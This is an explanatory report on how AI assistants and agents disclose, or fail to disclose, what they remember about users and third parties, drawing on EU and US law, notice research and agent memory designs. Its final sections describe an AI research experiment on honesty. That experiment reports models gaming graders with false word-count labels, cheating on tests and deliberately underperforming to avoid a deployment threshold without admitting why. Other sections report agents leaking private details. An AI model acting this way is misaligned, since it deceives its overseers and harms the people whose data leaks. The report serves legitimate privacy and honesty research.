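The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, including their health or performance at work. "Chronic migraine" and "struggles with deadlines" both fit. But a company must explain the logic behind its processing only when it makes a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing Ruth insurance would qualify, but choosing a train is too minor. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had rejected a customer after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually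 applied, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

The manager has rights too, even if they have never used the assistant. A provider would struggle to contact everyone users mention, so it would probably rely on the exception for disproportionate effort.

For logs, the main thing users must be told is how long they are kept. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries for "a limited time". If it told European users nothing more specific, it would struggle to show that it had given them either a storage period or the criteria for setting one.

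### Italy's cases against OpenAI and Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has applied these duties to two chatbots. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including informing users poorly, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The Garante examined ChatGPT's privacy policy from March 2023, before ChatGPT had memory. The policy was available only in English, and users signing up could not read it before they entered their details.

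OpenAI pointed out that a pop-up had warned users since ChatGPT's launch that its trainers might review conversations, and that it had published two help articles about this. The Garante replied that a company must put the required information in its privacy policy first, and that pop-ups and help pages are welcome additions but cannot replace the policy. It also objected that OpenAI had listed all its purposes and all its data together, without saying which data it used for which purpose, so users could not tell that "improving" the service included training a language model on their conversations.

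In March 2026, Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision, including the fine, because the wrong regulator had made it. The Irish regulator had recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, so the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland then. The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had informed its users properly. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up that question. A commentator at the Cross-Border Data Forum had doubted that the fine was proportionate but considered the Garante's findings "difficult to contest on the merits".

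Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) concerns Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. It found that Replika's maker, Luka, had not told users how long it kept their data or how it decided on that period. Luka also had not distinguished between using conversations to chat with the user and using them to develop its model. It had revised its policy by February 2024, but still gave no storage period. The authority fined Luka €5 million for these and other violations, and Luka appealed.

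Luka offered no defence to the charges, so the decision is less informative about hard cases. The company had earlier claimed to have a Dutch base, which would have made the Dutch regulator responsible, but gave no evidence of one. It would need such evidence to benefit from the argument that succeeded for OpenAI.

The decision also quotes European guidance that the duty to inform lasts as long as the company uses the data, and applies again when the company makes important changes. So a privacy policy that was accurate when Ruth signed up is not enough if the provider later starts building profiles, or if a court orders it to keep deleted chats.

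Regulators across Europe are now checking how companies carry out these duties. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board launched coordinated enforcement action on transparency* dates the start of the campaign to 19 March 2026 and lists it as covering all sectors. The EDPB's *CEF 2026* notes that the board, which brings the national authorities together, chose the topic in October 2025. The campaign could produce findings about assistants, though it does not target them specifically.

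### What Article 50 of the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act has its own article on transparency, Article 50, but it does not require anyone to disclose what an assistant remembers. It mainly ensures that people know when they are dealing with a machine or its products:

- Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect.
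- Organizations that use emotion recognition or sort people by biometric data must tell those people.
- Organizations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must disclose this, with some exceptions.

Only the rule on emotion recognition comes close to covering inferred attributes. The Act defines emotion recognition systems by their use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice. If an assistant concluded from the sound of Ruth's voice that she was anxious, the rule might require someone to tell her that emotion recognition was in use, but it would not require anyone to tell her what the assistant had concluded or stored. The rule would not apply if the assistant reached the same conclusion from her typed words.

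These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that it did not change the substance of Article 50. The only transitional period, for marking synthetic content from systems already on the market, ended on 2 December 2026, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

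The European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and there is a voluntary code on marking AI content, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 50 contains no duty to tell users what an assistant remembers, and neither document can add one. In the EU, that duty still comes from the GDPR.

### Notice at collection in California

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses, requires a "notice at collection". At or before collection, a business must tell consumers what categories of information it collects, why, whether it sells or shares them, and how long it intends to keep each category or how it will decide. If Ruth lived in Sacramento, a provider covered by the Act would have to explain its retention to her without being asked.

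The Act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that a business must reveal such inferences on request, including those it generated itself, but may keep its algorithms secret. The opinion does not settle whether the notice at collection must mention inferences. So in California, much as in Europe, Ruth gets general information at the start and her own profile only when she asks for it.

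### Alexa's delete button

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. An omission is deceptive only if it concerns a material fact. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception treated a fact as material if it was likely to affect a consumer's choices or conduct.

The FTC treats only some silence as deceptive. *International Harvester* (1984) involved a manufacturer that had not adequately warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. The FTC said there that half-truths are deceptive, and so is silence that leaves a false impression in the circumstances. It considered pure omissions, where the seller has said nothing on the subject, under unfairness instead. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

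Both headings appear in the FTC's case about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa stored each request as a recording and as a written transcript. Amazon told users they could delete their recordings at any time. In US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), the government alleged that until mid-2019 the deletion worked like this:

1. A user selected "delete recording".
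2. The play button and the written text both disappeared from the screen.
3. Amazon deleted the recording but kept the transcript in other databases.
4. Amazon went on using the transcript to improve its products, and did not tell the user.

The disappearing text suggested that Amazon had also deleted the transcript, so Amazon's screen design could mislead users even without a false statement.

Amazon also kept location data that users had asked it to delete. It noticed the fault in February 2018, wrongly recorded it as fixed that October, and was still finding errors in early 2022. The Justice Department says Amazon never told the affected users. In its complaint, the department alleges that Amazon's promises of deletion were deceptive, and that it was unfair not to tell users the deletion had failed, because they had no way to find out for themselves.

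Amazon settled for $25 million, and the FTC announced that the company would have to notify users of its retention and deletion practices. Amazon also could not create or improve a "data product" using data that people had asked it to delete. The US Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order* defines that term to include data produced by inference. By that standard, an assistant's provider could not keep refining a user's profile from a chat the user had asked it to delete.

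The case is a weaker precedent for adults than its $25 million penalty makes it seem, because the government sought that kind of penalty only for violations of the federal rule on children's online privacy, not for misleading adults.

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option raises a question similar to the one about Alexa's delete button, because ChatGPT can stop mentioning a fact while the source of that fact remains. OpenAI's position is stronger than Amazon's was, since it does not label the option "delete" and explains on a help page how this differs from deleting the source. The FTC would look at what a reasonable user takes the option to mean.

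Private lawsuits over the same conduct have been harder to win. *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, addresses claims by Alexa users under Washington State's consumer protection law, including complaints about recordings Alexa makes when it mistakes another word, such as "Lexus", for its name. The judge assessed the omissions by the "net impression" that Amazon's available disclosures would leave on a reasonable consumer. Amazon's published answers to common questions counted in its favour because the consumer did not need to have agreed to the disclosures. The Garante had not given OpenAI similar credit for its help articles.

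The judge was willing to assume that Amazon's promise of deletion was misleading, but the claim failed because none of the plaintiffs said they had tried to delete anything. On the complaint about mistaken recordings before 2019, the plaintiffs had no evidence that they had read Amazon's disclosures, so they could not show that misleading disclosures had harmed them. Most people never read such documents, so users of any assistant would find this condition hard to meet.

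### Notices that nobody reads

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandatory disclosure laws rarely work. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that these laws depend on too many people doing difficult things well. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to convey it, and users have to notice it, understand it and apply it to their own decisions. Each notice may contain more than anyone can absorb. Even a short one competes for attention with all the others a person receives, a problem they call accumulation.

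Experiments and browsing records suggest that few people read the terms and policies they are shown online. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visits to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

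A privacy policy barely changes what users know when so few of them read it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ruth doesn't know about her profile. If two users in a thousand read the policy and all of them understand it, the chance falls to 59.9%.

Shorter policies may not help much. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Chilton showed people different versions of a privacy notice before asking them for intimate information. Simpler wording and warning labels had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they revealed.

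A privacy policy can help users who never read it, because journalists and regulators can compare its promises with what the company does. The FTC based its deception charges against Amazon on statements the company had published about deletion, and would have had a harder case without them. But this helps Ruth only after someone has caught the company breaking a promise, and an unread policy gives her no notice, while she plans her trip, that the assistant has information about her migraines.

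### The right moment

*A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (Schaub, Balebako, Durity and Cranor, 2015) argues that many notices fail because companies show them at the wrong time, such as during sign-up, when people want to get started. Other times it lists include just before a sensitive use of data, when the context changes, and at regular intervals. It also recommends a short notice that covers what users wouldn't expect and leads to the rest of the information.

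The same group tested the timing of privacy notices in *The Impact of Timing on the Salience of Smartphone App Privacy Notices* (2015), by Balebako, Schaub and colleagues. Participants played a history quiz on a phone or in a simulation. Some saw a privacy notice in the app store, others when they opened the app, while they played or afterwards, and they later had to recall it. Those who saw it while they played remembered it significantly better than those who saw it in the app store.

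Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021), in *Bolder is Better*, tested short notices in a fictional fitness app on more than 2,000 people, who thought they were judging its design. Prominent notices made people more aware of what the app did with their data, especially when the practice was risky. A notice about health inferences might therefore attract more attention than one about a preference for metric units.

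People may remember a notice without acting on it. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) examined behaviour in a small field study in which phone users received messages about how often their apps had collected their data. 95% of participants reviewed their permissions, and 58% restricted some of them. The messages were about the user's own phone, which may be why they worked better than the general notices that Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested.

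An assistant can be just as specific when it tells Ruth why it chose the afternoon train. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point that disclosures accumulate is a reason to save such explanations for choices that matter to her.

The Garante's decision against OpenAI suggests that even a well-timed sentence would not satisfy Articles 12 and 13 by itself. That is sensible, because a sentence about one train can't explain legal bases and storage periods. But a company can then focus on the document that regulators check first and users hardly ever read. Regulators could reduce that risk by also asking companies for evidence that users know what the assistant keeps.

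### Keeping less instead

Lawmakers can also respond to unread notices by limiting what companies may collect and keep. These limits protect Ruth whether or not she reads anything, and a company doesn't need to explain a record it doesn't have. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that lawmakers can adopt disclosure rules instead of stronger measures because they find disclosure cheap and easy to agree on.

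Besides requiring companies to inform users, the GDPR allows them to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in effect since October 2025, allows companies to collect sensitive data such as health information only when strictly necessary for something the consumer has requested. Under the American rule on children's privacy, companies must delete children's data once it has served its purpose, even if no parent asks, as the FTC stressed in its advice to businesses after the Alexa case.

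Deciding what is necessary is difficult. Amazon argued that it kept children's recordings indefinitely so that Alexa could respond to them, parents could review them and its speech recognition could improve. The Justice Department answered that responding takes only a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping recordings forever. An AI assistant's provider could make a broader claim than Amazon's, because almost any fact about a user might improve some future answer. If that were enough to make a fact necessary, the provider could keep almost everything.

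A very strict limit would also have drawbacks. ChatGPT could point out Kaplan's fifth vaccine only because he had uploaded his lab results earlier. A rule against using old health data would have prevented that, even though he benefited and might well have agreed to that use of his data.

Limits are most useful as defaults for sensitive subjects. Ruth asked for help with an email, and the assistant didn't need to remember her migraines to write it. It could leave them out of its memory unless she chose otherwise, as Claude does by default. If she chose to have them remembered, she would already know about the note, so the assistant would have to tell her only about uses she didn't expect.

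## Agents that write their own notes about people

Unlike an assistant that helps write a single email, an agent that handles Ruth's work inbox every day needs to keep notes, because on Thursday it has to know what it promised a supplier on Monday. It also reads messages from people who never agreed to use it, and some of what they write will end up in its notes.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, traces the added risk to four abilities. Agents use tools to read and change things outside the conversation, remember information between sessions, plan in steps the user never sees, and sometimes exchange messages with other agents. Each ability adds places where personal data can end up. Ding and colleagues worry in particular that an always-on agent will silently record and later expose information that nobody authorized it to keep.

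### Notes, logs and screenshots

An agent's memory files contain what it chose to write down for later, while its action log records the steps it took and may include copies of whatever it saw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a product, no longer available, that operated a browser by taking screenshots of the window. If it had opened a user's inbox, a screenshot could have captured every message on the page, including those unrelated to the user's request.

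OpenAI kept the screenshots until the user deleted the chat, and then for up to 90 days, three times the limit for an ordinary deleted chat. It took none while the user controlled the browser, which protected any password she typed then but not the emails the agent opened. Business customers got a log of the conversations but not of the agent's individual actions, so Ruth's employer could have seen in it what she asked for, but not which messages the agent read.

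Software can also write notes about what someone does instead of what she says. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* gives the example of a web browser's note that the user regularly visits two sites to shop for specialty tea. Such notes are separate from ChatGPT's memories and have their own controls, so a user who checked only her ChatGPT memories would miss them.

### Claude Code's change to automatic notes

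Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to save notes by pressing the # key, which added a line to a file of instructions. They didn't need to be told about these notes because they had made them themselves. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), Claude now automatically saves what is relevant "to the work and to you".

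Anthropic's description of the notes has also changed. In June, *How Claude remembers your project* listed build commands, debugging insights, notes on the software's architecture, and the user's coding style and work habits. By late November, Anthropic listed four kinds of note: the user's role, expertise and working preferences; corrections; ongoing work and deadlines; and where to find outside information. Claude now skips architecture and debugging fixes, which it can work out from the code. The notes described are now more about the user and less about the software, though the documentation may have changed more than Claude's behaviour did.

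Claude Code saves notes automatically by default when it runs on the user's own computer. It shows a line such as "Saved 2 memories" when it writes notes and "Recalled 2 memories" when it reads them, so users learn about both saving and use, whereas ChatGPT's notice in 2024 covered only saving. The line doesn't show what the notes contain. To read them, the user types /memory and opens the folder, where she can edit or delete the notes as plain text.

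Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until the user or Claude removes them. A programmer who finds "new to databases" among the notes a year later may have no way to check whether she said that or Claude inferred it from a clumsy query.

### What open-source agents are told to save

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, publishes the memory instructions for its open-source Deep Agents software. LangChain tells the model to save useful information promptly, even if the user hasn't asked it to. The model should skip small talk and temporary facts, such as the user running late, and must never store passwords or other credentials. The instructions contain no rules about health or about people other than the user.

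In one of LangChain's examples, a user asks for sample code in JavaScript instead of Python. The agent replies "Let me save this to my memory", records that the user prefers JavaScript examples, and then supplies the code. Announcing the save is better than saving silently, but "this" doesn't tell the user what the agent is saving. She asked for JavaScript once, and she would have to open the file to learn that the agent had recorded it as a preference.

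OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, also keeps its notes as plain text files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says that the model remembers only what it saves to disk and that "there is no hidden state". The process of writing the notes is much less visible. Just before the software condenses a conversation that has grown too long, it runs a silent turn to remind the model to save anything important. This happens in a private copy of the conversation, so the user never sees it. A background process, now on by default, later moves selected notes into long-term memory and summarizes its changes in another file for the user to review.

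OpenClaw's *USER template*, the blank form the agent fills in to describe the user, has space for what annoys them and makes them laugh. It ends with a reminder that the agent is "learning about a person, not building a dossier". The sentiment is decent, but it gives the model no way to decide what to leave out.

### Twelve agents and whose account they keep

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined how such choices differ between assistants and agentic companions, which act as a friend or partner and may send messages first. From 93 suitable open-source projects, they chose twelve that differed in useful ways: four companions, four assistants, one system that serves as both and three components for building agents. They read the code, prompts and documentation, and separated rules that the code enforces from rules that the model only receives as instructions. They did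 not run the software, so they can show what a design allows but not how often the software does it.

The assistants and companions used much the same machinery. They differed mainly in what could become a record:

| System | What can become a record | What happens to old or deleted records |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (assistant) | What the user said; its instructions exclude the agent's own claims | Outdated facts stay beside the current ones |
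| Leon (assistant) | Facts, preferences and commitments from conversations | Leon marks deleted records, then erases them after a retention period |
| N.E.K.O (companion) | Conversations the user took part in, with her corrections | The history of corrections remains |
| Miru (companion) | The model's impressions of the user and the relationship | Separate code can revise or delete them |
| pulse (companion) | Separate journals about the agent, the user and their relationship | Outdated facts remain; the model gets a prompt to revise journals unchanged for 30 days |
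| Ombre-Brain (component for companions) | Memories with scores for importance and emotion | Low-scoring memories fade into an archive |

GAIA comes closest to recording only what the user said, but it relies on an instruction that the model could fail to follow. Miru and Psycheros, another companion, also store the model's own interpretation of the user. An agent's purpose does not determine how it keeps notes, since N.E.K.O, a companion, records corrections carefully, while Sentient, an assistant, stores facts about health and relationships.

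Suppose an agent tells Ruth, "I know you don't like early starts." She may have said so, the agent may have inferred it from her migraines, or it may have suggested a later train last month, stored that suggestion and now be repeating it as a fact about her. Feng and colleagues point out that users can't tell from a familiar reply which of these it rests on. The last case is particularly misleading because each repetition can look like new evidence for the claim. GAIA excludes the agent's own claims so that its guesses aren't later treated as facts.

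It would help if each note briefly stated its source, such as "Ruth said this on 3 May" or "guess, from two emails". The model could then answer truthfully if Ruth asked how it knew something.

It is just as hard for users to see how an agent revises its notes. While the user is idle, Sentient merges duplicate notes, resolves contradictions and may refresh its description of the user, who sees only that its replies have changed. Ombre-Brain uses a scoring formula to determine which memories fade, so a painful memory can persist because it was intense. Miru adds the user's responses to its unprompted messages to its record of the relationship, and Feng and colleagues found no code that shows the user that record. A user who ignored a greeting because she was busy would have no chance to explain why.

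### A colleague's illness

Suppose Ruth's agent reads this email from Tomas, a colleague in the warehouse: "My Crohn's has flared up, and I'm having hospital treatment every Tuesday until March. Please remember to keep me off those shifts, and keep the reason between us." The agent writes a note: "Tomas has Crohn's disease. No Tuesdays until March."

This note is good by LangChain's instructions because it will be useful for months, but it records more than the task needs. "Tomas: no Tuesdays until March" would produce the same shift plan, and the agent could delete it in the spring.

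The longer note is dangerous because agents send messages to other people. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with mailbox access gave someone other than its owner the full text of private emails, one of which contained another person's secret. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether Gemini would put remembered details into emails to outsiders. They invented users with 83 personal attributes each and used prompts that could draw out Gemini's memory of them. Gemini leaked 59 of the attributes at least once, including the names of relatives. If Ruth asked her agent to send the team next month's shifts with a short explanation of the changes, it could easily include Tomas's diagnosis.

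Tomas was asking Ruth to remember, but software may treat his request as an instruction to save, a risk he couldn't have foreseen. Jarin and colleagues also pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember", as an ordinary email might, and then asked for help with a task. Microsoft's Copilot stored 54 attributes, compared with 33 when the same kind of information came without such phrases. Claude stored 39 instead of 26.

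#### What the agent owes Ruth

Ruth needs to know the note exists, because Tomas asked her to keep his illness private and she can't protect a copy she doesn't know about. The agent should also ask her before it sends anything that mentions his health.

Even when the agent leaves personal details out of its notes, it should not withhold them from Ruth. If it summarizes her inbox and reports only that Tomas is unavailable on Tuesdays, it has hidden something he wanted her to know. The omission could be serious if he had added that his new tablets make him drowsy and he drives a forklift. The agent should show Ruth that email and let her decide what to do. It should not report him to the employer itself.

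#### What it owes Tomas

Tomas gave Ruth the information for a purpose. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, in which the test is whether information stays within the context and purpose for which someone provided it. Using his Tuesdays to plan shifts passes that test, but using his illness when Ruth later asks who could lead a new team does not.

Ruth's consent to the agent cannot stand in for Tomas's. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), which concerns an older EU proposal, gives a similar example. Alice and Bob have both let their email provider analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns about Carol, who has not consented. Tomas has not consented either, but unlike Carol, he wrote the email himself and may assume that only Ruth will read it.

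It is more important for the agent to use restraint with its notes about Tomas than to tell him they exist. The agent acts for Ruth, and an unrequested message about his diagnosis would alarm him. But if he writes to ask whether software reads his emails to Ruth, the agent must not draft a denial, though it can pass the question to her.

#### What it owes the employer

An employer that supplies the agent bears the main legal duties. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *Data protection and privacy risks* that organizations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal information, including information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. When these people don't know their information is being processed, the ICO calls it "invisible processing" and expects organizations to inform them within a reasonable period.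 Unlike a chatbot provider, Tomas's employer can easily contact him.

Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, addressed agents' memory in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Inside Privacy's law firm summary, *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, reports that the guidance calls for clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long. Organizations also need to know where personal data is kept, including in memories and logs, so that people can exercise their rights, according to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*. Ruth's employer therefore needs to know that her agent keeps notes about staff and have a way to find and delete them, but this doesn't entitle Tomas's manager to browse the notes for diagnoses.

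If Ruth connected her own agent to her work email, her employer may not know that these records exist. When she connects it, the agent could warn her that it will read and keep information about her colleagues, and that she should check whether her employer allows this.

### Asking first, reporting later or keeping a file

Suppose Ruth's agent writes 40 notes in a week, two of them about somebody's health. It could ask her before it writes each note, report its notes when it finishes a task, or keep them in a file she can open.

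| Method | When Ruth finds out | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before each note | Before the note exists | She can prevent it | 40 questions a week, most of them trivial |
| Reporting after a task | After the agent may have used the note | She sees the notes together with what the agent did | A long list can hide the two that matter |
| Keeping a readable file | Whenever she opens it | It takes none of her time and stays available | She may never open it |

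Answering 40 questions at ten seconds each would take Ruth less than seven minutes. The bigger danger is that she would approve the note about Tomas out of habit. An agent that works overnight would also have to wait for her or continue without the note. Asking works better if the agent asks only about the two health notes, and it can ask a useful question: "Shall I record why Tomas is away on Tuesdays, or only that he is?" If she refused, the agent wouldn't save the note, but the email would still be in her inbox and perhaps in the agent's log.

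For ordinary notes, such as a supplier's new delivery day, the agent can tell the user after it saves them. An always-on agent has no clear finishing point, so it could report once a day, with anything about health or other people at the top. The report should include what the agent noted, such as "I noted that Tomas can't work Tuesdays until March and left out the reason," rather than just "Saved 2 memories." The user would then also know what the agent had decided not to keep, which she couldn't learn from the file. But a report at six o'clock is too late if the agent emailed the team at noon, so the agent still has to ask before it sends sensitive information to anyone.

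### Whether a readable file is disclosure enough

Many developers of open-source agents would say that the notes file already lets users see what the agent remembers. Users can open the same text that the agent reads, whereas ChatGPT's users see a summary of their profile. An agent's user can also search the file, correct it and compare it with last week's copy. People who install an agent on their own computer usually know how to open a text file, and a daily report would repeat what they could look up.

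Some users also prefer not to read what their agents write. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. Most of the women described the agent as a romantic partner. One rarely interfered with what her agent wrote in its diaries. Another worked hard to give hers an email account so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. For these two women, checking the records would have been a kind of intrusion.

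But people only learn what is in a file if they open it. Feng and colleagues cite research that found smart speaker owners made limited use of their recording histories. People don't read privacy policies much either. Anthropic lists "I don't know what auto memory saved" among the most common problems programmers have with Claude Code's memory. The solution is to open the folder, which presumably many of the people with this problem hadn't done.

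A readable record may also be incomplete. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues compared the memory pages of five chat products with what questioning the products revealed. They gave their invented users unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely. On average, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the pages showed. For Claude, direct questions and the page each revealed about 21 attributes, but all the methods together found 26, so the page had missed about five. For ChatGPT, they found 67 attributes, 33 of which were on the page. These products store memories on the company's servers. The gap should be smaller for an agent that reads its notes from a local folder, though the folder still won't contain every log or screenshot.

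Feng and colleagues propose "protective visibility" as a compromise. Users need not read an agent's diary about itself, but they should always be able to inspect and correct records about themselves, and to see actions that affect anyone outside the relationship, such as public posts, purchases and messages to other people. The woman who rarely interfered with her agent's diaries made a similar distinction. When the agent mentioned her occupation in a forum post, she made it delete and revise the post.

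However, she could act only after her occupation was public, and being able to inspect a record would not have changed that. The agent needed to ask her before posting. A file is useful once something has prompted the user to look at it, because she can then check whether a report was accurate. When the notes are about health or other people, the agent should prompt the user to look.

Tomas can't open Ruth's file, however readable it is. He could learn about it only from his employer's notice to staff, which he might not read. If the agent had written only "no Tuesdays until March", his diagnosis would not be in the file.

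## Training a model to report on itself: OpenAI's confessions experiment

An agent that tells Ruth "I noted that Tomas can't work Tuesdays and left out the reason" is reporting on its own conduct, and the report is useful only if it is true. In late 2025 Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training can improve such reports. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output after its answer, which OpenAI calls a confession, stating whether the answer had followed its instructions. The experiment did not concern memory, and only part of the method would help an assistant tell Ruth about a note on her migraines.

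### The confession and its separate reward

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model answers a request. Graders score the answer for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message asks for a confession.
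3. The model lists every instruction and objective the answer should have met, whether stated or implied, and assesses whether the answer met each one. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate grader scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

The researchers added the confession step to 25% of the training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

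In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the real counts differ. These labels could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, the model reports that the answer did not meet the word counts.

Suppose an answer that fools the grader earns 10 points and an honest confession earns 2. If one reward covered both outputs, confessing would expose the trick and lose the model the 10 points, so training would favour concealment. With separate rewards, the model keeps the 10 points and earns 2 more by admitting the trick.

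Even with this separation, a model could still earn the confession reward with a convincing lie. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the grader will usually be easier to convince with the truth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. If it then denies cheating, it might also fool the confession grader half the time. But a model that cheated deliberately can confess and point to the line of code where it did so. If the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more than lying.

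OpenAI tested this argument by using a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions in the word-count task. During training, the model's answers got better at fooling the grader, while its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it admitted nearly every failure to meet the word counts. The result is encouraging, but a wrong word count is an easy fault to point out. If a grader overlooks the main fault in a more complicated answer, it may give full marks to a confession that lists only minor ones.

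### What the model admitted and what it missed

The researchers ran 12 evaluations covering following instructions, resisting attempts to get around the model's rules, factual accuracy and impossible tasks, such as writing a script that takes almost no time to run. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that in 11 of the evaluations the model confessed to at least half of its violations.

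OpenAI gives an average false-negative rate of 4.4%. This is the share of all runs, including those with nothing to report, in which the model broke its instructions and did not report it. The share of violations that went unreported is much higher, at about a quarter, based on the average confession rate of 74.3% given in Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior*. For example, a model that breaks its instructions in 17 of 100 runs and confesses in 13 of them has unreported violations in 4% of its runs, but fails to report 24% of its violations.

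The model also confessed to things it had not done. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives these results for five tests of hallucination, meaning false information that a model makes up:

| | Model reported a hallucination | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained one | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer did not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to about 95%, and the summary doesn't explain the rest. On these figures, the model reported 93% of its hallucinations but also wrongly reported one in about a fifth of the answers that had none. A false alarm does little harm when engineers read the confession. If an assistant made the same error about memory, it would tell Ruth that her migraines had affected a choice they had nothing to do with.

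When the model failed to confess, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or it had not recognized its mistake. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to detect bad behaviour, not prevent it.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the training made it much more likely to say that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. The model may have become more thorough more than it became more honest, since it had often raised the subject before the training.

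Results appeared to get worse on one evaluation, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. This gave it a reason to answer questions incorrectly. In most of the missed cases, the trained model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold. An assistant could fail in the same way by telling Ruth that it had chosen an afternoon train without saying that the migraines were the reason.

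In a small reproduction, abhishuoza trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than OpenAI's, on the word-count task. Its confessions became more honest and stayed honest when a system prompt said that a reviewer liked confident answers or that failures would count against its score. When the prompt instructed it to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures. Telling untrained models to number every word before reporting removed most of their errors, so many false reports came from not checking. A comparable step for memory would be having the model search its notes before it says what they contain.

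### Reporting records instead of conduct

The model confesses when asked, whereas a forthright assistant would tell Ruth about the migraines before she asked. Because confessions are rewarded separately from answers, admitting a fault doesn't reduce the answer's reward, but the confession reward also gives the model no direct reason to volunteer anything in its answer. OpenAI found that the model admitted faults in confessions even when its answers hid them. The assistant could therefore plan Ruth's trip without mentioning her health, then write a fully honest confession that only the provider reads.

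*Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* comes closer to unrequested disclosure. It describes training GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 agents to call a reporting tool whenever they behave deceptively. But the tool reports wrongdoing to the people supervising the agent. Using a note about a user's migraines to plan their trip is usually legitimate, so an assistant must also judge whether the user would want to know that it used the note.

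A confession draws on the instructions and the answer, which are both in the model's context. Many records about Ruth are not, so training can teach the model to say that such records may exist, but not what they contain.

Models also have difficulty reporting how a note they can see influenced an answer. Barak and colleagues tested whether confessions helped a monitoring program detect that a hint or bias had affected an answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with a confession than with the model's written reasoning. They note that they designed confessions to report violations, not influences. A note about a user's migraine is more like a hint than a violation, so this result is a reason for caution about relying on confessions to reveal the influence of memory.

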